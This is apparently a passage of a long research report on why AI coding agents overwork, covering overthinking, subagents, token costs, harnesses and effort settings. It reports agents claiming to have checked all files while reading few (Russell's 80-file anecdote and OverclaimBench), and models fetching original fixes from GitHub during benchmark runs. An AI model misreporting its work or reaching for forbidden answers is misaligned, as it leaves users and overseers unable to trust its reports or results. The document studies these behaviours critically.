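The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when the problem had no solution, and most of them declined to answer less often than GPT-4o. They did detect that something was wrong with the problem. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem was solvable in 95.5% of its responses, on average in the second paragraph of its reasoning. It then reread the question, guessed what the user meant, made an assumption, doubted it and started again.

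These word problems can't be solved without the missing number, but a coding agent can usually complete a request despite a missing detail. If it doesn't know whether the shop's owner wants a test, it can fix the bug with or without writing one. The experiment therefore doesn't predict how many tokens a vague coding request will waste, but it does show that a model can notice missing information early and keep guessing when it could have asked or chosen a default.

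Similarly, Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 can overplan when a task is ambiguous. To prevent this, it recommends instructing the model not to work out established facts again, reopen decisions the user has already made, or describe options it won't pursue. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the model does these things.

Newer tests show the same problem in small open models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as they noticed. The models still reasoned at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, though they needed no more than about the first quarter of that reasoning to find the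 gap. The 83 human participants showed no detectable difference in the time they spent on the two kinds of question.

This gap is much smaller than the one Fan and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence of progress because the questions and the prompt were different. Tsvilodub and colleagues also retrained several of the models with a reward that penalised any reasoning after the model had decided whether anything was missing. The reasoning became 44% shorter on average, and the models became better at recognising when not to answer, which suggests that the extra reasoning was not useful.

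### Reasoning instead of looking

An agent can often run a command to find something out, without long speculation about the result. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that speculated anyway. Some planned at length and did almost nothing. Others issued a series of dependent commands without checking whether the first had worked, or ended the task because of a predicted outcome they hadn't tested.

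Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored nearly 4,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 10 for these habits, without information on whether each run had solved its task. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Models with higher scores solved fewer tasks, but this compares different models, and a weak model may well both speculate more and write worse patches.

The score does not measure surplus work either. It counts ending a task too early, which is doing too little, and o1 scored slightly better at high reasoning effort than at low, although it used more tokens. The harness changed o1's score most. When o1 could call tools in a built-in format instead of writing commands as ordinary text, its average score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and the share of tasks it solved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Current coding agents such as Codex have tool calls built in, so the 2025 scores probably overstate how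 often these agents speculate in this way.

The best measurements for a current model come from Kimi-K3, because its reasoning is fully visible. Zeng and colleagues had it work on real tasks while a second model deleted repetition and padding from its reasoning at every turn. Kimi-K3 then chose its next action from what remained. On SWE-bench Verified, the second model deleted 41% of the reasoning, and the share of tasks Kimi-K3 solved went from 89.0% to 89.5%. On MCP-Atlas, it deleted 46%, and the share fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all the reasoning did far more harm, lowering the share to 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 56.0% on MCP-Atlas.

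The reasoning of a strong 2026 model is useful as a whole, but it could apparently be much shorter. Some of the rest is also unneeded, though less obviously. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi-K3 repeatedly wrote out a supposed version of the project's original fix from memory and later abandoned it.

Anthropic has tried to make the amount of reasoning depend on the question. It says that Claude models since version 4.6 can decide when to think, and that they answer easy questions directly. Claude Fable 5.2 is an exception, since at high effort and above it thinks before almost every reply. Outsiders can't check how much of this thinking is necessary, because Anthropic doesn't release its full text.

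### Handing small jobs to subagents

A subagent is another instance of a model that receives part of a task, works on it in a separate conversation, and sends back a report. Delegation can save tokens because shorter conversations leave less to reread at each step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything from the earlier steps. Over 20 steps, it rereads 190,000 tokens (0 + 1,000 + 2,000 and so on, up to 19,000). If the work is split into two separate conversations of ten steps, the model rereads 45,000 tokens in each, or 90,000 in total. If the second conversation also has to carry a 1,000-token report from the first through all ten steps, the total rises to 100,000.

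Delegating a job of one or two steps to a subagent saves almost nothing. The subagent still needs its own instructions and a description of the job, and it may have to open files that the main agent has already read. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 strongly tends to use subagents, and may start one to explore code when a single text search would be faster and sufficient. It also says that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, which multiplies cost and time on small tasks. But for Claude Fable 5, which is meant for jobs that take hours or days, Anthropic recommends using subagents frequently and giving the model guidance on when to delegate.

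*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tests three coding agents on the same tasks with subagents switched on and off. The table gives the results for 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, most of them small repairs.

| Agent and model | Tokens per task, off | Tokens per task, on | Solved, off | Solved, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 1.34 million | 3.37 million | 71% | 71% |
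| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 1.02 million | 2.14 million | 83% | 59% |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 0.98 million | 1.01 million | 77% | 59% |

Working in parallel didn't save time either. Claude Code needed 27.8 minutes per task with subagents and 17.5 without. Li and colleagues examined runs by hand, including some on much longer tasks. The most common failures were starting so many subagents that the budget ran out, stopping subagents before they had finished, and letting one agent overwrite another's work.

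Subagents were more useful on the longest tasks, which called for tens of thousands of lines of code. Claude Code solved 21.4% of these tasks with subagents and 7.1% without, a difference of only four tasks out of 28. All the agents ran at their highest reasoning effort, and the researchers had switched on modes designed for delegation. The experiment therefore shows the extra resources that delegation uses on a small task, but not how often agents would delegate under ordinary settings.

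A task's structure matters as well as its length. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When to Use Subagents* that delegation helps when a task splits into parts that hardly depend on one another. GPT-5.6 Luna working alone solved 77.1% of a set of difficult command-line tasks, where each step builds on the last. Three general-purpose multi-agent systems using the same model solved between 69.1% and 73.1% and read at least a fifth more tokens. But all three systems scored higher than the single agent on a set of everyday assistant tasks.

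A subagent may be worthwhile even for a small search if it is cheap enough. *Delegent* (2026) describes a harness in which a small, fast model investigates the code and runs the tests while the expensive model makes the changes. Each report is limited to 150 words, so the expensive model has little extra to reread. An agent that starts a second copy of the same expensive model for one text search gets neither the lower price nor the short report.

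### When exploration is worth its cost

Calling exploration unneeded because it led nowhere relies partly on hindsight. If the shop's fault could be in any of three files, an agent may have to open all three, and the two without the fault are still worth opening. Claude Opus 4.6 explores more at the start than earlier models did. Anthropic says this initial work often improves the final result, although the model may also gather extensive context or follow several lines of research without being asked.

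On some tasks, agents explore too little. *SWE-sweep* (2026) asked four models to find and fix bugs in 100 projects without telling them where the bugs were. In the median run, the agent read 2.6–6.9% of a project's files, depending on the model. The agents opened a relevant file for 23.4–38.5% of the bugs and resolved only 1.3–5.0%. Reading more would probably have uncovered more bugs, but it would not have been enough, because most bugs stayed unresolved even when the agent edited every relevant file.

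The number of files opened or steps taken doesn't show whether exploration was useful. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* cites a 2025 finding by Majgaonkar and colleagues that failed runs are consistently longer than successful ones, although the agent had identified the file that needed changing in 72–81% of the failed runs. Task difficulty could explain both the length and the failures, so the extra steps may have done no harm. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on tidy and messy versions of the same code. On one group of tasks, agents opened more files in the tidy version because the same logic was spread over more, smaller files, but they solved just as many tasks.

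Removing the work and letting the agent continue is a better test. Zeng and colleagues deleted the repetition and filler that their judge had marked. On SWE-bench Verified, deleting it a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through a run did not change the share of solved tasks. On MCP-Atlas, deleting it after the first turn lowered that share from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way, so some of the text that looked like waste had been helping. Deleting it after the second or third turn had little effect.

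These experiments did not remove the detours, so the largest category of waste was identified only by a judge that had already seen how each run continued. To test whether the exploration was needed, researchers could stop many runs just before the agent begins to explore, let half of them continue freely, and make the other half start on the fix with the information they already have. If both halves solved equally many tasks, the exploration was unneeded. If the restricted half solved fewer, the exploration was useful on average, even though most searches found nothing.

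## What unneeded work costs, and what effort settings change

An agent that takes three times as many steps as a task needs can cost its user five times as much. A step is one call to the model, and on every step the provider charges for reading the whole conversation again.

### How the bill grows

Suppose the first step has S tokens of input and each step adds g tokens to the conversation. The model reads S tokens on the first step, S + g on the second, and so on. Over N steps this adds up to:

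```
input tokens = N × S + g × N × (N − 1) / 2
```

With S = 20,000 and g = 2,000, the model reads 200,000 + 90,000 = 290,000 tokens in a run of 10 steps. In a run of 30 steps, it reads 600,000 + 870,000 = 1,470,000 tokens, about five times as many.

Output costs more per token than input, but there is much less of it. Suppose the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens that each step adds to the conversation. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the short run costs $1.16 for input and $0.10 for output, and the long run costs $5.88 for input and $0.30 for output.

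Most users pay far less than this because of prompt caching. The provider keeps the part of the conversation it has already processed and charges less to reread it. On Opus 5.5, storing new tokens costs $5 per million and rereading stored ones costs $0.20 per million. The 30-step run stores 78,000 tokens once each, and its rereads total 1,392,000 tokens. The table gives the total cost of each run, with a 100-step run added.

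| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 290,000 | $1.26 | $0.34 |
| 30 | 1,470,000 | $6.18 | $0.97 |
| 100 | 11,900,000 | $48.60 | $4.43 |

With caching, a run with three times as many steps costs 2.8 times as much, so moderately long runs are no longer disproportionately expensive. Very long runs still are, since ten times as many steps cost 13 times as much, and rereading makes up more than half of that bill.

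OpenAI charged a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens on GPT-6 Astra, and at its prices the 30-step run costs 3.2 times as much as the 10-step run. Discounts have since grown. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists cached input at a twentieth of the normal price, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists it at a fortieth.

Caching only helps when the harness and the provider both support it. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) compared the same tasks in Claude Code and Codex. With Claude models, more than 90% of the tokens in Claude Code were cache reads, while Codex recorded none. Runs in Codex cost about six times as much with Opus and nine to ten times as much with Sonnet. These costs are the harnesses' own estimates, not invoices, but the example above gives a similar ratio (6.4) for 30 steps.

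A long pause also removes the discount. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so if a slow test run or a wait for the user's answer takes longer, the harness has to store the whole conversation again. A pause that long just before the last step of the 30-step run would add about 36 cents to a 97-cent bill.

By the same formula, needless reading costs the most at the start of a run. If the agent opens an irrelevant 5,000-token file on step 3 of 30, the file is part of the input on the 27 remaining steps, which adds 135,000 tokens in total. Those tokens cost 54 cents without caching and 5 cents with it. Opening the same file on step 29 costs about 2 cents with or without caching.

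An agent can also waste steps without reading anything unnecessary. Anthropic reports that in coding loops, Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes requests one file per step when it could request several together. If the agent in the example fetched the same material in 10 steps of 6,000 tokens each, it would read a total of 470,000 tokens instead of the 1,470,000 it reads in 30 steps.

Real bills are often higher than those in the example. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of harder coding tasks, agents cost an average of $2.30 to $3 per task. Ordinary work may cost even more, since *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that real runs were two to three times as long as benchmark runs, in both tokens and steps.

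### The harness's share of the bill

The size of the starting context and its growth depend partly on the harness. Liu and Han (2026) measured this effect in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in three harnesses. Claude Code, the most elaborate of the three, begins every conversation with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, compared with 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line.

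The tasks were 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, and four also attempted the other 447. The researchers blocked internet access because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the original fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They also repeated many runs unchanged to see how much the results varied by chance.

Switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the hard tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On the larger set, Claude Code, the most elaborate harness, and mini-SWE-agent, the most minimal, had practically the same success rate. The average difference was 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

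The same was not true of cost, at least for some models. The table gives the average cost of one attempt at a hard task, in Chinese yuan or US dollars, depending on the vendor's price list.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, first run | ¥1.81 | ¥0.97 | ¥0.56 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, second run | ¥2.09 | ¥1.06 | ¥0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ¥0.98 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 |
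| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so each solved task cost ¥4.28 with Claude Code and ¥1.36 with OpenCode. With Opus 5.5, the choice of harness made little difference. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reported that the study's first version, from October, covered five models and put the largest gap at three times.

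In the DeepSeek row, mini-SWE-agent sends by far the least text at the start, yet it cost the most because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code. The conversation grew by roughly 1,000 to 1,300 tokens per step in all three harnesses, so after a hundred steps the accumulated history was much larger than any harness's instructions. Trimming those instructions therefore saves little if the agent then takes more steps.

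Cost also varied more than success in other comparisons. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found that tokens per solved task differed by up to fortyfold across three open-source harnesses, while success rates for the same model stayed within 8 points of each other. HarnessTax, a study of seven models in Claude Code, Codex and a minimal harness called Pi, also found that the harness affects cost far more than success, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

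Still, a user can't assume the cheapest harness is as good as the others. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, most differences were under 2 points, but the model Inkling scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode. The gaps can be larger outside programming. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests everyday digital work, reports that GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of the tasks in Codex and 13% in Qwen Code.

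### What an effort setting changes

Few users choose a harness for its token use, but many can change the effort setting with one click. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic promoted this setting while business customers were increasingly worried about their AI bills.

Anthropic trained its models to respond to the effort level much as they respond to an instruction in the prompt. Hallie explains that reasoning, tool calls and messages to the user are all billed as output tokens at the same price. But each round of tool calls also adds a step, so an agent that reads more files at high effort increases both N and g in the formula.

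In one of Hallie's illustrations, the high-effort run produces about seven times as many tokens as the low-effort run for the same prompt. She also says that higher effort generally doesn't add work to simple tasks. If Claude plans to test three explanations for a bug and the first one is right, it will typically skip the other two. The Fable 5 guide mentioned earlier is less reassuring about routine work.

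A token cap, which Anthropic's customers set with the `max_tokens` parameter, only cuts a response off, which can make a task fail. Liu and Han recorded 34 attempts by the Qwen model mentioned above in which the cap cut off a response and OpenCode did not ask the model to continue. All but one failed. Claude Code hit its cap 52 times with the same model on the same tasks, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the cap.

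Users can also cap a run's cost, steps or time. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) allowed $3 per task on SWE-bench Verified and $5 on a harder benchmark, and limited one of its two harnesses to 250 steps. Such limits prevent a runaway bill, but they wouldn't stop the long patch in the shop example, which would cost far less than $3. Anthropic's task budgets are gentler because the model is told the limit and tries to finish before reaching it.

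Lower effort does not reliably shorten what the user has to read. Anthropic says that on Claude Opus 5 the setting controls how much the model thinks, not how long its answers are, so a customer who wants short answers has to ask for them. More generally, though, Anthropic says effort affects all of a model's output. Both statements can be true if effort on Opus 5 mostly changes the reasoning and tool calls and leaves the final message at its usual length. A 600-token final message costs only 1.5 cents on that model, so shortening it mainly saves the reader time.

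Higher effort can also make the result worse. OpenAI's *Model guidance* warns that more effort can lead GPT-5.5, an earlier 2026 model, to overthink, search unnecessarily and produce lower-quality output when a task has conflicting instructions, weak stopping criteria or open-ended access to tools. OpenAI made medium effort the default for GPT-5.5 and advises customers to raise it only when their own tests show a measurable gain.

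The warning makes sense for a request such as "improve the order list". The request doesn't define when the list is good enough, so an agent set to be more thorough will keep finding things to improve. If the request is "the last five orders are missing", the agent can stop once it has checked that they appear.

### How much better the results get

Ideally, customers could look up a model's cost and success rate at each effort level, but this information is patchy for late-2026 models. Hallie plots both against effort, but labels the curves as illustrations, not benchmark data. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Fable 5.2 with its competitors gives most scores at each model's highest available effort, so those scores don't show how much performance a customer would lose at a lower setting.

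Anthropic says that at medium effort, Claude Fable 5.1 roughly matches the results of its predecessor, Fable 5, at lower cost. At low effort, it often costs about as much per task as the smaller Opus and Sonnet models but scores higher. The improvement over Fable 5 is largest at the higher settings, so the extra effort does seem to improve results on hard tasks. Anthropic gives no figures for these claims about its own product.

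An outside test suggests that the savings are not automatic. *Fable 5.1 vs Fable 5* (Bray, 2026) compared the two models over 57 paid runs. At the same effort setting, the newer model always wrote more output tokens: 1.37 times as many at low, 1.12 times at high and 1.30 times at max. Anthropic had cut the price of cache reads by 75%, but Bray cites a measurement by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, in which the cost per task rose by 18%, from $3.14 to $3.69. The cheaper cache reads didn't help much because the newer model wrote more and the price of output had stayed the same.

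Bray's figures also support Anthropic's caution that the same effort level means different amounts of thinking in different models. A customer who moves to a new model and keeps the setting at "high" therefore gets a different amount of thinking. Newer models may also need less output for the same work, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says of those two models, released in November 2026.

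The highest effort level is the hardest to justify for ordinary work. For Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommended the second-highest level for most coding and warned that the highest can produce runaway token use in long runs. It suggested medium or low for tightly scoped work. A one-line fix is tightly scoped, so I expect low effort to be enough for it, though nobody has published a measurement that would confirm this.

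### Waiting, reviewing and maintaining

The tokens used on unneeded work often matter less than the time it takes. In *EverydayBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about four minutes per task at high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 took seven, and Claude Fable 5.1 took more than eight. Opus and Fable each passed 55% of the 77 tasks, and Sonnet passed 48%, so Fable's extra minute per task did not give it a higher pass rate than Opus.

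The price of Anthropic's fast mode gives a rough idea of what waiting time is worth. For Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode doubles the price and makes the model up to 2.5 times as fast. Suppose a run normally costs $3 and takes ten minutes, all of it spent generating output. In fast mode it would cost $6 and take at least four minutes, so the customer would pay an extra $3 to save up to six minutes, or at least $30 per hour saved. That is a good deal only if a programmer is waiting for the result. Removing unneeded steps, by contrast, saves both time and tokens.

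Unneeded code costs more to review than to generate. The additions in the shop's long patch might come to 2,000 output tokens, which cost 4 cents on Opus 5.5. If a programmer who costs $60 an hour needs three minutes to read them, the reading costs $3, or 75 times as much. The three minutes are a guess, since the studies of surplus code described earlier counted lines and units but didn't time readers. Even if the guess is ten times too high, the reading still costs 30 cents.

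Extra maintenance work comes later and is harder to trace to a particular patch. Suppose the shop's owner decides that an empty order list should count as one page. Both versions of `page_count` return 0 for no orders, so both need a small change. In the long version, a test that expects 0 also fails, and whoever makes the change has to work out whether the shop still needs the behavior it tests. They also have to update the document, or it will mislead the next reader, who may well be another agent.

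*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) comes closest to measuring this. It gives agents a chain of requests on the same project, each building on the earlier changes. Agents completed no more chains in any of the three richer harnesses than in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the rate at which the agent broke something that had worked was 26% in mini-SWE-agent and 36% to 62% in the richer harnesses. The other three models mostly did about as well in either kind of harness. Because the experiment varied the harness and not the amount of surplus code, it can't show that unneeded code caused the breakages. It does show that a richer harness doesn't by itself make the code easier to build on.

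### When the more expensive run is cheaper

Cost per solved task is a better measure than cost per attempt, because a cheap run that fails still costs money and somebody has to notice the failure. *Zero2Repo* (2026) provides the data to compare the two on 17 large tasks in which agents build a whole project from scratch. A task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes.

| Model and harness | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
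|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | 10 | $58.54 | $5.85 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 5 | $84.59 | $16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 11 | $178.33 | $16.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 14 | $195.69 | $13.98 |

Opus 5.5 cost more in total in OpenCode than in Claude Code, but less per solved task, because it solved three more tasks. It also cost less per solved task than Kimi K3 in both harnesses, though its total cost was more than twice as high. Each configuration ran only once per task, so a difference of three tasks could be partly luck.

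Sonnet 5.5 looks like the obvious choice at $5.85, but only if failures cost nothing beyond the tokens. Let F be the cost of discovering and dealing with one failed run. Sonnet failed 7 tasks and Opus in OpenCode failed 3, so the full cost per solved task is:

```
Sonnet: (58.54 + 7F) / 10
Opus:   (195.69 + 3F) / 14
```

The two costs are equal when F is about $17, which is less than 20 minutes of the $60-an-hour programmer's time. If a failure wastes more than that, Opus is cheaper overall, despite its much larger bill.

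The same reasoning applies to effort. Hallie points out that on hard work, a smaller model at the limit of its ability may use up many attempts, while a larger one finishes in fewer steps. OpenAI likewise attributes GPT-6 Astra's lower cost per task to fewer tokens and fewer retries. Extra checking is worth paying for when it prevents enough failures. On a one-line fix that the agent would get right at any setting, there are hardly any failures to prevent, so the user pays for the checking and gets nothing back.

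## How overworking differs from lack of ability

A model has the ability to do a task if it can produce a correct result, and it overworks if it does more than that result needs. An agent that adds twelve tests to a one-line fix has overworked, but it has still fixed the bug. By this definition, the short and long patches in the shop example show the same ability, since both make the third page appear.

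Overworking and lack of ability could still go together in practice. A weak model might add code because it can't reliably identify which change matters, in which case models would overwork less as they improved. Evidence against this explanation would include two models that solved equally many tasks but left different amounts of unneeded code, or one model whose unneeded work changed while its success rate stayed the same.

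### Models that solve equally many tasks

In the runs that Goel and colleagues analysed, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4%. But their necessity precision on code, the share of code units needed to pass the task's tests, was 0.922 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.789 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The 95% intervals do not overlap (0.903 to 0.942 and 0.759 to 0.820).

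The kind of task each model solved doesn't explain the difference. On 99 tasks that all 18 models solved, the Gemini Flash models still left significantly more unneeded code than the developers did. Small patches don't explain it either. Patches with only one code unit automatically score 1, and they make up 62% of Sonnet 5's patches, but the models ranked in almost the same order when all such patches were excluded.

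Thirty-nine pairs of models have resolve rates within three percentage points of each other, and in 19 of those pairs the intervals for necessity precision don't overlap. Fourteen of the 19 include a Gemini Flash model. The other five compare GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.1 Sol with a model that writes leaner patches, so the difference is not confined to one company's models.

### What 18 models can establish

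Goel and colleagues also compared how the models ranked by resolve rate and by necessity precision. A rank correlation of +1 would mean the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. The correlation was −0.10 on SWE-bench Verified and −0.59 across 17 models on the longer DeepSWE tasks. On DeepSWE, then, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

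Before the main experiments, the researchers registered two conditions as evidence that necessity is a separate quality: a correlation below 0.5 and at least one close pair with non-overlapping intervals. The data met both. They had planned to use a score that included tests and documents, but later switched to code alone. The original score gives a correlation of +0.07 and leads to the same conclusion.

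The correlation of −0.10 is uncertain because it comes from only 18 models. If they were a random sample of models, the true value could lie between about −0.55 and +0.4. The study gives a narrower interval, −0.28 to +0.05, but that comes from resampling the tasks and applies only to these 18 models. Leaving out Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of them, changes the correlation to −0.25. Seven of the models are Claude models and seven are GPT models, so the 18 amount to fewer than 18 independent observations.

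The data therefore make it unlikely that better models reliably leave much less unneeded code, but they can't show that a model's ability and the amount of unneeded code it leaves are unrelated. The comparison of Sonnet 5 with Gemini 3.7 Flash is stronger evidence because it uses more than 380 patches from each model and doesn't depend on any assumption about models in general.

The DeepSWE result is harder to interpret. Stronger models solve harder tasks, which might leave more room for unneeded code, but the correlation is still −0.52 when models are compared only on the same tasks. Perhaps stronger models build more than the task asks for. They may also handle more cases that the tests don't cover, and the method would count that code as unneeded even if the user would want it. Goel and colleagues treat their DeepSWE figures as an upper bound on unneeded code for this kind of reason. Models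 of similar ability also differ on this benchmark. Kimi K3 solved 66.4% of the tasks with a necessity precision of 0.822, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 68.1% with 0.730.

### One model, with more or less extra work

Several experiments described earlier changed how much work a model did without much changing its success rate. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks when researchers told it to write new test files, and Kimi-K3 solved about as many SWE-bench Verified tasks with the padding deleted from its reasoning. When models audited their own patches, their average necessity precision rose from 0.924 to 0.944, and nearly all the patches still worked.

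The self-audit also shows that the models could recognise some of the excess, since they dropped many of their own unrequested changes but hardly any of the code that the tests needed. They were able to identify the changes they dropped as excess, but hadn't used that ability while writing. But they kept more than half of the unrequested changes, even when they had to justify every block. Either they couldn't tell that nobody had asked for those changes, or they judged them worth having.

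### Leaving things out as a skill

The distinction is open to dispute, because overworking can itself be seen as a lack of ability. Knowing what to leave out is part of programming well, so a model that can't tell a useful check from a useless one lacks a skill, whatever its resolve rate. On this view, the resolve rate covers only the part of the job that is easiest to measure, which is passing the tests.

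A study by the AI evaluation organisation METR supports the view that passing tests is a low standard for code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, to review 296 agent patches from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, without telling them who had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers would still reject about half of the agent patches that pass the tests.

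Unneeded code caused an unknown share of those rejections. The maintainers could reject a patch for not solving the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor quality, which covered both verbose code and departures from the project's style. Some rejections were therefore for code that failed in ways the tests had missed. Leftover debugging files, another kind of surplus, did not contribute to the rejections because METR told the maintainers to ignore them in the first few patches and removed them from the rest.

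METR doesn't conclude that the models lacked the ability to do better. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different for current models.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and decided which requirements a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that misses any of these requirements scores zero. The requirements can limit a patch's scope, for example by specifying which files the agent may change, how many lines it may add, or whether the change must stay inside one function.

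On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, though GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter of the tokens. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest subset, compared with around 10% for the previous Opus model. That page is a customer story about Cognition, which sells a product built partly on Claude, so both companies had reason to present the result favourably.

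Even taken at face value, the rise doesn't show that Fable 5 learned restraint, because a patch can score zero for a bug or a poor design choice as well as for an unnecessary file. Opus 4.8 failed one task because of a design choice that had nothing to do with excess. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function, but Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line, so the maintainer had made this a reason to reject the patch.

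FrontierCode also grades only the patch. An agent that read half the project and reasoned for an hour before making a perfect change would lose no points. Fable 5 can therefore score much higher and still, as Anthropic's own guide warns, gather more context than routine work needs.

### Building something that already exists

In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) grade the agent's conduct as well as its code. Their benchmark has 60 tasks written by senior engineers, each based on a point where a leading model had failed. Another model reads the record of the run, inspects and runs the code, and checks the work against a list of requirements that the agent never sees.

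In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and new database structures, and 267 tests passed. But the app already had this feature, and Opus had come across the code for it during the run. A good engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what the user found missing from it. Since the new feature worked, the failure was in deciding what to build, not in programming ability in the narrow sense.

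Another task looks like the one-line fix in the shop. The user asks the agent to correct a typo in a configuration file, but deploying the correction could replace the load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across the servers. The agent needs to notice this and warn the user before deployment, so it fails if it only corrects the typo. The task requires some extra reading and a sentence of warning, but more code would not help.

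Heiner and colleagues offer two explanations of how these failures are related. An agent that accepts requests without examining them might both miss the load balancer and rebuild the donation feature, so one improvement would help with both. Alternatively, an agent that becomes more suspicious might catch more hidden dangers but also object to harmless requests. The published leaderboard gives only one pass rate per model, so readers can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

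The sudo L7 leaderboard suggests that passing tests and good judgement are different things. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% of its attempts and Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%, a gap small enough to be chance. On SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues reported Opus 5.5 well ahead, at 89.4% to 76.4%. However, the settings were not the same, and only 14 of the 374 requirements that decide a pass on sudo L7 concern reusing existing features or avoiding needless complexity. Sonnet's successes came mostly from being careful about what it claimed to have done. The pass rates are therefore weak evidence about overworking in particular.

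Whether overworking counts as a lack of ability depends partly on what "ability" means. A model can overwork without lacking the ability to write working code. But if ability includes judging what a project needs, some overworking is a lack of ability, and the changes that remained after the self-audit are the most likely examples. This matters for the remedy, because an instruction to leave out extras can only remove those the model can recognise.

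### Too much in one place, too little in another

Agents also skip work that the user explicitly requested. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune (2026) about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check one by one. It reported checking all 80 but had opened only 11.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In its benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent is asked to review a set of files, for example to decide whether a payment service is ready for release. The files always fit into the model's context, the text it can take in at once, so a lack of space can't explain why an agent missed a file. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appears only in that file.

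In 67.9% of 1,140 runs by 12 models, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In about four-fifths of those runs, it either claimed to have covered everything or didn't mention the gap. The researchers made the reviews demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so the rate for everyday requests is probably lower.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. The agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, but only 1.8% when they hadn't. The models could usually recognise a defect once they had seen it, and they missed most of the defects in partly read files because they hadn't read the relevant lines.

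Five of the models also appear in Goel and colleagues' study, which makes it possible to set unneeded code beside skipped reading.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved | Necessity precision on code | Reviews that reached every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.2% | 0.898 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 0.924 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.4% | 0.928 | 18% |
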